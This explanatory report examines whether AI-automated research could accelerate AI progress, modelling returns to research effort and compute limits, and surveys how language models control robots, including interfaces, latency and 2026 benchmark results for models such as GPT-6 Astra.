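As MacAskill and Moorhouse's condition implies, a one-off gain in productivity can't keep AI progress accelerating, because later improvements are usually harder to find.

Economists study this question by measuring software efficiency, also called algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can get the same AI ability from less computing. It has grown quickly. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

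Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling, however, takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. Dividing the extra work by the extra labour gives

length of next doubling / length of last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

At *r* = 1, each doubling of software efficiency needs twice as much research as the last, but twice the labour is available to do it, so progress keeps a steady pace. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs only 1.78 times as much research as the last, so it takes 0.89 times as long. Small differences in *r* have a large effect over ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient.

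| *r* | Research needed for the next doubling | Time for the next doubling | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 | 1.78 times the last | 0.89 times the last | about 3 years |
| 1.0 | 2.00 times the last | the same | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times the last | 1.35 times the last | about 27 years |

Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" cause one. But if *r* is 0.7, progress slows even in a laboratory staffed entirely by AI, unless it gets more chips.

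To estimate *r*, Cunningham and colleagues compare how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that efficiency tripled each year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also tripled each year, which makes *r* about 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown.

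The estimate could easily be too high or too low. Other estimates of the annual gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small models (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) to tenfold for the whole process of building a model (Ho, 2026). If research effort tripled each year, those gains imply an *r* of about 0.4 and 2.1 respectively. Effort may also have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless algorithms have improved correspondingly faster, that would mean a lower *r*.

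The value of *r* can also fall over time. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Agents may quickly make the easiest improvements, the low-hanging fruit, and then make little further progress by themselves.

### How close is the loop today?

People still do much of the research, so the present loop is weaker than the fully automated one. Its strength also depends on how much research output rises as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from past models that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If *r* is 1, progress slows unless those 4.5 points roughly double research output, which is about 15% more output per point.

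They then compare this threshold with recent history. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If each point raised research output by 15%, output should have risen about tenfold. Anthropic staff estimated a fourfold gain, which is 9% a point if AI gave researchers no benefit at the start. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would be about 4% a point.

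This comparison is fairly good evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but weaker evidence about the loop now, because Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit of each point to be growing. If the entire fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, its recent value would be about 17% a point, just above the threshold. The threshold also depends on *r*. If *r* is 2.1, the highest of the values above, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below even the 9% average. But a fourfold gain in the work of engineers raises research output by less than fourfold, because research needs other inputs too.

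### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

The most serious objection to a rapid loop is that testing ideas about AI takes computing power. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training runs of its models only 10%. A laboratory that doubled its AI researchers without adding chips could think of more experiments but could not run more of them.

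In a simple version of the argument, labour and computing contribute equally to research, so doubling labour alone raises output by only about 41%. Progress then accelerates only if *r* exceeds 2 rather than 1, and at *r* = 1.2 each doubling of efficiency takes about 26% longer than the last. If researchers can't make any progress without more experiments, extra labour soon adds nothing.

Estimating the effect from spending on AI labour gives a similar result. Estimates from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) imply that one more point on the Epoch index is worth about as much as having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If AI labour makes up a fifth of a laboratory's research spending, that point raises research output by only 3% to 6%. AI labour would have to make up at least half of the spending to reach the 15% threshold. No laboratory publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think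 it is probably still low. The 2023 estimates may also understate what a smarter model is worth in research today.

Nobody knows how well extra labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing, but their results were inconclusive. Researchers can save some computing by testing ideas on small models or abandoning poor experiments early. Evidence from OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that chips were scarce there. When the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on them fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models absorbed about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

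Small experiments may not be enough, either. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones, which suggests that many improvements help only with more training compute. On a fixed stock of chips, an AI researcher might discover good methods that its laboratory doesn't have enough compute to use. Another possible explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers have had little reason to look for methods that suit a fixed supply of chips because they have expected the supply to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might find some.

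Better AI can also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. This could strengthen the loop, but building chips and data centres takes longer than copying software. In the United States, local opposition helped cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

An acceleration might also be brief or uneven. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one. Making that part 100 times as efficient would not quite double the efficiency of the whole, and further progress would depend on the other part. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI could rapidly get better at work with quick, reliable tests, such as programming and mathematics, but improve much more slowly at messier tasks, which may include controlling robots.

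## How does an AI model control a robot?

A language model can direct a robot through interfaces at several levels, from setting the force in each motor to training a separate neural network to control the robot. At the lowest level, the model has to handle the physics itself, many times a second. At higher levels, other software handles the physics, and the model does what it is better at, such as recognising objects, planning and writing code. When Berman and colleagues tested the same models through several of these interfaces, the interface and the robot's body affected the scores as much as the choice of model did.

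### One plate, five interfaces

The table uses the example of a seven-jointed arm moving a plate from a kitchen counter to a stove. Berman and colleagues tested language models on simulated kitchen tasks like this one through two of the interfaces, gripper commands and supervision of a policy. They tested the other three on pendulums, legged robots and similar machines, so for those the table shows how each would apply to the plate.

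| Interface | The model receives | The model outputs | Other software supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor torques | Joint angles and speeds, camera images | A turning force for every joint, many times a second | Sensor readings and motor drivers |
| Gripper commands | Camera images and force readings after each movement | Seven numbers for the hand's next movement | Conversion of hand movements into joint movements |
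| Control program | The instruction and a list of available functions | A program, usually in Python | Functions for finding objects, grasping and moving |
| Supervised policy | Camera images and the policy's proposed movement | Approval, an edit or a replacement | A trained policy |
| Reinforcement learning | A description of the robot and task, then training results | A scoring formula, a network design and a training schedule | A simulator and a training algorithm |

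**Motor torques.** A torque is a turning force. Even to hold the arm still, each motor must apply the right torque to counter gravity, and that torque changes whenever the arm bends or picks something up. If the torques need updating 100 times a second and the job takes 20 seconds, the model must produce 2,000 sets of seven numbers, plus commands for the fingers. Knowing what plates and stoves are for hardly helps the model choose those numbers.

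**Gripper commands.** Three of the seven numbers move the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. Ordinary software calculates which joint angles will put the gripper in the right place (inverse kinematics), and motor controllers hold the joints at those angles. The model still has to judge distances from pictures. Berman and colleagues gave models a cursor to move over the gripper camera's image, which let them look up which object was at any point and how far away it was. The cursor helped every model a great deal, while depth maps and outlines of the objects made little difference.

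**A control program.** Here the model does its work before the arm moves. For the plate, it might write:

```python
plate = find_object("plate")
while not holding(plate):
    grasp_edge(plate)
    plate = find_object("plate")
set_down_on("front burner")
```

The loop makes the robot try again after a missed grasp, without waiting for another reply from the model. But if the plate is too heavy to lift, the program will keep trying forever. The program also depends on the functions it calls. If `find_object` mistakes a white tray for the plate, the robot will put the tray on the stove. Programs can also work at a lower level. For the four-legged robot, models wrote programs that calculated the joint forces directly.

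In the **supervised policy** tests, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each seven-number movement, and the language model could pass it on unchanged, adjust it or substitute its own. Supervision helps only if the language model can tell good proposals from bad ones. On tasks that MolmoAct already handled well, it did worse under every language model than it did alone, partly because the language models overrode movements that would have worked.

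**Reinforcement learning.** The language model writes a reward function, a formula that scores each attempt. For the plate, the formula might give a few points for bringing the hand closer, more for lifting the plate and most for leaving it on the burner. A training algorithm then runs many attempts in simulation and adjusts a policy to score higher. Berman and colleagues let models run up to 32 copies of the simulator at once and gave them four hours to train a policy for a legged robot. If the formula rewards only closeness, the arm may learn to hover over the plate and never pick it up. The finished policy runs without the language model, so it can react quickly, but it has learned only one task and may behave differently on a real arm.

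### From choosing skills to writing programs

The first influential systems kept language models well away from the motors. In 2022, a model could describe how to clean up a spill but didn't know what a particular robot could do or what was in the room. It might suggest a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that had none. SayCan, a system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built at Google, restricted the model to a list of skills the robot had already learned, such as "pick up the sponge". It scored each skill as follows:

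score = chance that the skill is a useful next step × chance that it will succeed from here

The language model calculated the first number from the instruction and the steps taken so far. The second came from a value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate from the robot's camera images whether a skill would work.

Suppose the robot has to put a plate on the stove but is still on the other side of the room. The language model might give "pick up the plate" a score of 0.6 and "go to the counter" 0.3. No plate is within reach, so the value function gives the same two skills 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter. The system then adds that step to the record and scores every skill again.

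The language model in SayCan received no images of the kitchen. It supplied general knowledge about the order of steps, while separate policies controlled the robot's movements. Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 tasks with a real robot and found that including the value functions nearly doubled its performance. However, the robot could perform only the skills on its list, and people had to train each new one.

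Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, replaced SayCan's list of skills with programs. They showed OpenAI's code-writing model Codex several commands with matching Python code, then gave it a new command to write code for. SayCan would have needed a specific skill to move a drink can slightly to the right, but a program could grasp the can, look up the gripper's position, add ten centimetres, move there and let go. When someone asked for the same movement "faster", the model doubled the speed in the code. If a program called a function that didn't exist, the system prompted the model to write it.

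Liang and colleagues compared this approach in simulation with a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On multi-step tasks with unfamiliar instructions and details, the programs succeeded 80% of the time and the trained policy never did. On familiar tasks that required spatial precision, the trained policy succeeded 97% of the time and the programs 89%. These results are good evidence that programs adapt more easily to new instructions. They are weaker evidence of how well the programs would work in real kitchens, because Liang and colleagues demonstrated the system on real robots without measuring how often it succeeded.

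The programs also depended on what the other software could detect and do. No perception function of the time could describe a path as "bumpy", for example, and the movement functions had few adjustable settings. The system couldn't tell whether a program was correct before running it. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation, identifies physical grounding as the main bottleneck. Code consists of exact symbols, but the contact between a gripper and a plate varies continuously, is partly random and depends on how well the robot is calibrated.

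*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) places SayCan, which chooses one action at a time, and Code as Policies, which writes all the choices into a program, at opposite ends of a spectrum. Programs are also useful because an agent can store them and repair them later. Current coding agents often combine the two approaches. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes a set-up in which the agent takes a camera image, writes a short program, runs it on the arm and looks again. This requires no demonstrations of the task, and stronger models have made it much more practical, because those of 2022 were poor at spatial reasoning. Programs can now also call a VLA as a function, so they depend less on hand-written movements.

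### How a VLA learns to move

Both SayCan and Code as Policies left the detailed movements to software that had no general knowledge of the world. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) tried to use such knowledge to control the movements themselves. They built the first VLA by training a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and outputs text, to output robot movements.

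RT-2 writes each movement as a string of whole numbers. It divides the range of each of the hand's six motions, and of the gripper's opening, into 256 steps. One extra number marks the end of the task. If a single command can move the hand up to ten centimetres either way, each step is about 0.8 millimetres. The model can then learn to answer "what should the robot do to put the plate on the stove?" like any other question about a picture, with the recorded movement as the correct answer.

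The recordings came from 13 robots that Google ran in an office kitchen for 17 months. According to Understanding Robots, a website that covers the field, they contain 130,000 demonstrations. Brohan and colleagues mixed these with pictures and text from the web, because a model trained further on robot data alone generalised less well. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did no better than its predecessor on familiar tasks but was about twice as successful with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. It could move a can onto a picture of a heart, although the robot data contained no such task.

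RT-2 did not learn any new motions from the web data, though. It could pick out a rock as an improvised hammer, but web data about hammering would not enable it to swing one. This suggests that better general knowledge makes a robot much better at choosing which of its skills to use, but that the skills have to come from another source.

RT-2 was also slow. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and ran in a data centre. It produced one to three movements a second. A version with five billion parameters produced about five movements a second.

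A year later, *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) described a faster VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The model has 3.3 billion parameters, of which about 300 million form an "action expert", a part of the network that handles only the robot's joints and movements. Each training example pairs two or three camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint angles at one moment in a demonstration with the 50 movements that came next. The network learns to predict those movements. Developers often record demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely.

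Training has two stages. Pre-training used more than 10,000 hours of data, including recordings of 68 tasks on seven types of robot, as well as public data from other robots. Some tasks had far more recordings than others, so Black and colleagues gave each combination of task and robot a weight of *n*^0.43, where *n* is its number of samples. A task with 100 times as much data counts only about seven times as much. Post-training then used cleaner recordings of a particular task, from about five hours for a simple one to more than 100 for a complex one.

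Almost nothing goes wrong in polished demonstrations, so a policy trained only on them doesn't learn what to do after a bad grasp. Mixed-quality data include many recoveries, but a policy trained only on those data learns to work less efficiently. Black and colleagues found that pre-training often helped on new tasks, sometimes doubling the score, though they ran only ten trials per task.

### Producing a second of movement at once

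π0 generates movements by flow matching, a technique related to the one behind many image generators. During training, the software takes a recorded sequence of movements *A* and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

noisy sequence = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

At *τ* = 0 the sequence is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the recording. The network receives the noisy sequence together with the images, joint angles and instruction, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording, *A* − *ε*. When the robot is working there is no recording, so π0 starts from random numbers and takes ten small steps:

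new sequence = old sequence + 0.1 × predicted direction

Suppose one number in the sequence should be 2 centimetres but starts at −3. If the model predicts perfectly, the direction is 5, each step adds a tenth of that, or 0.5, and the number reaches 2 at the tenth step.

Starting from noise is useful when there are several good ways to move. A hand can move around a bottle on the left or the right, but a network trained only to minimise its average error may produce the average of the two paths, which runs into the bottle. With flow matching, one random start can lead to the left-hand path and another to the right.

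The 50 movements that π0 produces together are called an action chunk. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, a chunk covers one second of motion, and Black and colleagues could compute it in 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. If π0 had to run once for every movement, it could supply only about 14 of the 50 commands the robot needs each second. Producing 50 at a time lets it generate movements much faster than the robot carries them out.

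In practice, the robot carries out 25 of the movements, half a second's worth, then takes new images and computes a new chunk. Computing accounts for about 15% of each half-second cycle. Working in chunks slows the robot's reactions, because π0 doesn't use new images partway through a chunk. If the plate slips just after the cameras have taken their images, the first corrected movement may come about 0.57 seconds later (the 0.5 seconds until the next images plus 0.073 for computing). Longer chunks would need less computing but would leave the robot without visual corrections for longer.

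### The latency gap

A legged robot can't wait even half a second to correct its balance. At Berman and colleagues' estimate of 83 decisions a second, it has 12 milliseconds for each. The language models managed only 0.2 to 0.4 a second. The gap is

83 / 0.4 ≈ 208 and 83 / 0.2 = 415

so the models were roughly 200 to 400 times too slow. If a robot's legs gave way with its body 30 centimetres above the floor, it would hit the ground in about a quarter of a second. The model's next command would arrive ten to twenty times later than that.

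Developers would have to halve the response time eight or nine times to close this gap. Images and reasoning widen it. With one or two images, a reply usually took 5 to 15 seconds. At a high reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds, which is about 1,200 to 5,000 times too slow.

Chunks alone wouldn't solve the problem, because controlling a robot requires quick responses to events as well as enough commands. A language model could in principle write 415 commands in one reply, enough for five seconds of walking, and the robot would never run short of commands. But the robot couldn't respond to anything that happened during those five seconds, such as a foot slipping.

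Delays matter much less for an arm bolted to a table. While the model computes its next command, the motor controllers hold the joints still, the plate stays in the gripper and the stove stays where it is. Waiting slows the task but usually doesn't make it fail. According to the appendix to their report, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator between commands for the legged robots but not for the arm.

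If moving the plate takes 40 commands and each takes 5 to 15 seconds, the job takes about three to ten minutes. *Understanding Robots* describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block in a paper-covered bowl by controlling an arm directly, while a specialised model took seven seconds.

Delay also becomes a problem for a fixed arm when its surroundings move. During a five-second delay, a conveyor belt running at ten centimetres a second carries a part half a metre, so the arm would reach for an empty spot. A plate that starts to slide out of the gripper will be on the floor before the model receives another picture.

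### Pairing a slow planner with a fast controller

Engineers can avoid much of the delay by dividing the work. A large model decides every few seconds what to do next, and a smaller policy or conventional controller decides how to move. Researchers sometimes call these "system two" and "system one", after psychologists' terms for deliberate and automatic thought.

The walking policy that followed a language model's speed commands is one such controller, and it kept the four-legged robot balanced between messages. π0 can similarly take instructions from a separate vision-language model, which breaks "clear the table" into steps such as "pick up the napkin" for π0 to carry out. In 2024, Black and colleagues found that these intermediate instructions improved results but that instructions from a human expert improved them more, so better planning could still make the same robot policy more useful.

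The planner's delay still limits how quickly the robot can safely travel. If the robot walks at half a metre a second and receives a new command every five seconds, it covers 2.5 metres between commands. To receive one every half metre, it would have to slow to a tenth of a metre a second. It would not have to slow down if the fast controller could avoid obstacles by itself.

Good reflexes also won't correct a bad plan. When Berman and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real four-legged robot through an office, the model detected a small bin but wrongly judged that it was out of the way. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg on it and dragged it a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot.

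The two parts also differ in size. According to Understanding Robots, the largest widely used VLAs have about 15 billion parameters, while estimates for GPT-6 Astra are in the trillions. A small model can run on the robot and keep working when the internet connection fails, but it has less general knowledge and adapts less well to new settings.

Researchers disagree about whether robots will always need both a large model and a separate policy. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Understanding Robots that one large model might eventually reason well and produce good movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton was more sceptical because Astra is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot. For legged robots, the latency figures clearly support Shen's view for now. For an arm doing slow work on a table, a single model can already control everything, so the case for a separate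 policy depends more on speed, cost and reliability.

### Isola's case for control from the cloud

The usual way to make a robot more intelligent is to build or adapt a model for that type of machine and run it on board. Isola argues that general-purpose language models could spread through robotics much faster. They run in data centres, aren't tuned to any particular robot and already have the infrastructure to serve huge numbers of users. He compares such a model to a puppeteer. The robot sends its sensor data to the model, which sends back commands.

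On this view, a connected machine might need only a software update that gives the model access to its sensors and motors. Improvements to the model in the data centre would then reach every connected machine at once. Isola's claim is mainly about how quickly AI could spread. He accepts that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than those with dedicated systems. But a mediocre controller that works on a million existing machines could matter more than an excellent one that engineers must adapt to each type of robot.

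His caveats about latency and reliability still apply. The internet connection adds to the models' own delay, and unreliable control matters most where a mistake could injure someone. He also expects that a model will need users' permission to control their machines, but warns that hackers might exploit the same connection.

For now, the model's computing seems to cause more delay than sending data over the network. Sending π0's data over local Wi-Fi added only 13 milliseconds. A distant data centre would add more, but the language models in Berman and colleagues' tests took seconds to reply.

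The argument is strongest for machines that are stable and already have fast controllers, such as fixed arms and slow wheeled robots. A cloud model can choose where these machines move, and their controllers can handle the rest. The argument is weaker for machines that expose only their motor torques, and for those whose manufacturers don't want to open up their controls. Isola also suggests that a car might be as easy to control as a factory arm, which seems too optimistic given the current speed of language models. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 35 to 70 metres in the 2.5 to 5 seconds between a model's commands. The model could choose the destination, but the car would still need its own software to drive.

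## How well do general-purpose models control robots?

By late 2026, the best general-purpose models beat specialised robot models on several simulated tests of picking up and placing objects. They did worse on tasks that involved precise contact or moving targets, and they usually needed seconds to choose each movement. The improvement was sudden. In July, the best model in Anthropic's tests completed about one in eighteen tasks when it controlled an arm directly. In September, researchers ranked OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra above 40 specialised models on a public robotics benchmark.

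### Project Fetch

The first of these experiments tested programming more than movement. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers into two teams and gave each team a four-legged robot and a day to make it fetch a beach ball (*Project Fetch*, 2025). None of the eight had much experience with robots, and only one team could use Claude. The teams had to connect a laptop to the robot's camera and to its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Then they had to write a program to drive the robot, track its position, and finally make it find and retrieve the ball without human control.

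On the four programming tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team 361. Claude helped most with connecting to the hardware. The team without it believed wrong advice online and gave up on the easiest method until the organisers gave them a hint. Neither team got the robot to retrieve the ball by itself, and Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, couldn't connect to the robot.

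Ten months later, in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the same programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 finished the four tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds, about 19 times faster than the team with Claude, and wrote about a tenth as much code.

The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it controlled the pushes poorly. People with a handheld controller had learned to guide the ball in a day by watching where it rolled and adjusting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that did fetch the ball, so the robot was capable of the task.

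The 19-fold difference therefore measures how quickly people and models get through documentation and code. It is little evidence of physical skill, because none of the tasks required the model to control the robot's legs at a low level. The experiment also had only two teams, too few to estimate precisely how much Claude helps people. But connecting unfamiliar equipment is a real obstacle to using robots, and Opus 4.7 removed most of it in minutes. Ilie and colleagues add that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to make its models better at robotics.

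### Direct control before Astra

Berman and colleagues tested physical skill more directly in July 2026. Their arm tasks came from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Each model attempted 40 tasks five times each, for 200 attempts in total. Claude Mythos Preview did best, succeeding 11 times (5.5%). MolmoAct, the VLA used in their supervision tests, scored 86%, according to Understanding Robots.

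That comparison probably exaggerates how much better MolmoAct is at unfamiliar work. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) criticise LIBERO because developers often train and test their policies in nearly identical environments, so a policy can score well by repeating movements it has practised. Berman and colleagues made three new tasks from LIBERO's existing scenes, and MolmoAct completed none of them on its own. When Mythos Preview supervised MolmoAct, the pair completed a significant share, although each model had only 36 attempts at these tasks.

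Much of the language models' trouble was in judging where things were. On ten of the tasks, the cursor for checking objects and distances in the gripper camera's image raised Mythos Preview's successes from 3 in 50 attempts (6%) to 16 in 50 (32%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A compass reading also helped every model that steered the simulated four-legged robot. The models had some ability that they couldn't use without better information about position, so a test with camera images alone can understate what a model could do with a simple tool.

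Trials in Anthropic's office exposed similar weaknesses. No model could guide the real four-legged robot through a full lap of the corridors using only its camera. Some missed an opening as the robot passed it, or incorrectly judged that the robot had turned into a corridor. In another trial, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target, a table, reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it.

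### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

Robocurve, an independent evaluator of robot models, noticed the improvement soon after Astra's release. Its co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that Astra succeeded at placing a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5. One easy task isn't enough to tell how general the improvement is, but other researchers soon tested Astra on much larger sets of tasks.

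In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra on all 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for a two-armed robot. Astra received three camera views and the positions of the arms, then chose where each gripper should go next. Conventional software worked out the joint movements. The setup used no trained robot policy and gave Astra no ready-made commands for picking up or placing objects.

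Astra's average success rate over 2,100 attempts was 22.5%. The best of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard, DM0.5, averaged 19.3%. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.9% through the same interface, so the software around the model can't explain Astra's result. These success rates for Astra and the two highest-ranked specialised policies show very different strengths that the averages hide.

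| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA G0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Average of the five | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

Without the open-ended tasks, DM0.5 would take first place from Astra, 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra also received a short description of each task and its scoring from RoboDojo's documentation. The specialised policies ran without it, so the comparison isn't entirely even.

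Results on individual tasks differ even more. Astra arranged blocks to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised policy exceeded 5%. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's play but never completed the task, while GalaxeaVLA G0.5 completed it in 90% of attempts. Astra often seemed to understand what to do but then lifted an object to the wrong height or approached it from the wrong angle. While building a tower, it reached for the next block and knocked over the blocks it had already stacked.

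Zhang and colleagues say that Astra's vision or the interface, rather than a poor understanding of physics, might be responsible for some of this. Later experiments suggest that the interface mattered a great deal.

### More steps and better harnesses

In October, *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reported much higher scores for an Astra agent with a different harness. The agent sorted objects according to a spoken-style instruction in 92% of attempts, compared with 30% when Astra controlled the grippers directly. Its success rate at picking an item from a moving conveyor belt rose from 4% to 34%. Astra still took time to respond, but these results show that the September scores were not the limit of what the model could do.

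*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) made two other changes. It first let Astra study the demonstrations that developers normally use to train specialised policies. Astra wrote itself notes, saved useful movements and prepared programs to adapt them, without any change to its weights. The study then gave Astra up to ten times the usual number of steps to finish each task.

With both changes, Astra's success rate on RoboDojo reached 81.9%. The extra steps roughly tripled the rate, which implies it would be about 27% under the normal step limit. That is only slightly above Zhang and colleagues' 22.5%, though the two teams' set-ups differed in other ways. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore seems to have come from letting Astra detect its mistakes and try again. The gains were largest on the precision tasks.

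The notes from demonstrations made more difference on four humanoid tasks from a benchmark called SIMPLE, where they raised success from 70.8% to 90.8% under the normal step limit. They helped much less when the test tasks differed from the demonstrations. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a single demonstration reduced Astra's overall success, and *VICTR* (2026) found in a pilot study that ten demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5, a successor to the VLA π0. Astra may need many examples and time to turn them into notes and code. A brief look at someone else's movements might be as likely to distract it as to help.

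Retrying is a legitimate skill, but the extra steps make these scores hard to compare with those of specialised policies, which had the standard limit. The scores also depend on simulation, where an arm can press, slip and start again many times without wearing out a motor. On real robots, the same team found that safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to finish on time often prevented such repeated attempts.

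### RoboLab-120 and the price of success

The most widely reported comparison uses Nvidia's RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks designed to avoid LIBERO's weakness. The policies learn from recordings of real robots and encounter the simulated scenes only in the test, so they can't succeed by memorising those scenes. In Yang and colleagues' original tests, π0.5 did best, with a success rate of 28.0% overall and 13.5% on the most complex tasks.

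Nvidia later tested Astra in two set-ups, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time as a direct policy and 74.8% as an agent in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, but Nvidia had not run it under the same conditions. Of the specialised models Nvidia did run, its own Cosmos3-Nano-Policy scored 36.8% and π0.5 again scored 28.0%.

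Each successful task cost about $36.40 in model charges with the agent, compared with $1.96 with the direct policy. If those figures are total spending divided by the number of successes, 100 attempts would cost about $2,720 with the agent and $130 with the direct policy. The agent would complete eight or nine more tasks, at roughly $305 for each extra one. For most jobs, it would make more sense to let the direct policy try again, provided the failed attempt hadn't broken anything.

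Even the direct policy averaged 18.56 seconds per decision, or about three minutes for ten decisions, whereas the specialised models took milliseconds. Yang and colleagues found that performance on RoboLab-120 corresponds fairly well with performance in real-robot benchmarks, but they showed this for specialised policies. The correspondence might not hold for a model that takes so much longer to react.

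The joint research team also tested Astra on RoboLab and called its success there moderate. RoboLab supplies no training demonstrations, so Astra couldn't prepare notes in advance. The result is a useful check on Astra's near-perfect scores on other benchmarks, which partly measure how well it can adapt examples of almost the same task.

Costs vary widely with the task and interface. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested Astra on simulated tasks that require a robot to remember how many times something has happened, where a hidden object is or how someone performed a movement. Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%), at an average cost of $0.39 per attempt. It needed fewer than ten calls per attempt because it chose positions for the gripper to reach and left the path between them to other software. The best specialised entry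 on the leaderboard scored 60.8%, although its developers reported 75.5% after training on nine times as much data. DM0.5 had beaten Astra on memory tasks in RoboDojo, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from one benchmark's categories.

### Other models and a humanoid

Another general-purpose model soon performed about as well as Astra. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four general-purpose models on RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.3 overall and Astra 76.0, but each model attempted each case only once, so the difference is too small to show which is better. The top specialised policy, Paimon, scored 77.5.

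These scores include partial credit and are averaged over four kinds of test. Astra scored 99.4 for following instructions, well above any specialised policy in the comparison. In general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and using two arms, the four language models scored between 38.8 and 46.7, while the listed specialised policies all scored above 63. None of the language models earned any points for stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps.

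Huang and colleagues attribute most manipulation failures to the models' limited understanding of how to hold and use particular objects. Explicit advice about grasping a pot helped, so some of that knowledge might be easy to supply. The models were also sensitive to bad camera images. When the researchers dropped frames, covered part of a lens or added noise, GPT-6.1 Sol's instruction-following score fell 77 points from 95.5, while Opus 5.5's fell 20. A warehouse robot will eventually have a dirty lens, so this difference could matter more than a few points on the main leaderboard.

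On 25 November, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published the simulated humanoid test in which no model loaded any laundry. According to Laurente-Ticong, the nine language models could practise each of ten household and industrial tasks five times and save instructions for later. The test then placed them in scenes with different layouts and lighting.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit, and fully completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5. The original GPT-6 Astra, released eleven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 46.1. With models improving this quickly, a ranking from September is a poor guide to what they could do by the end of November.

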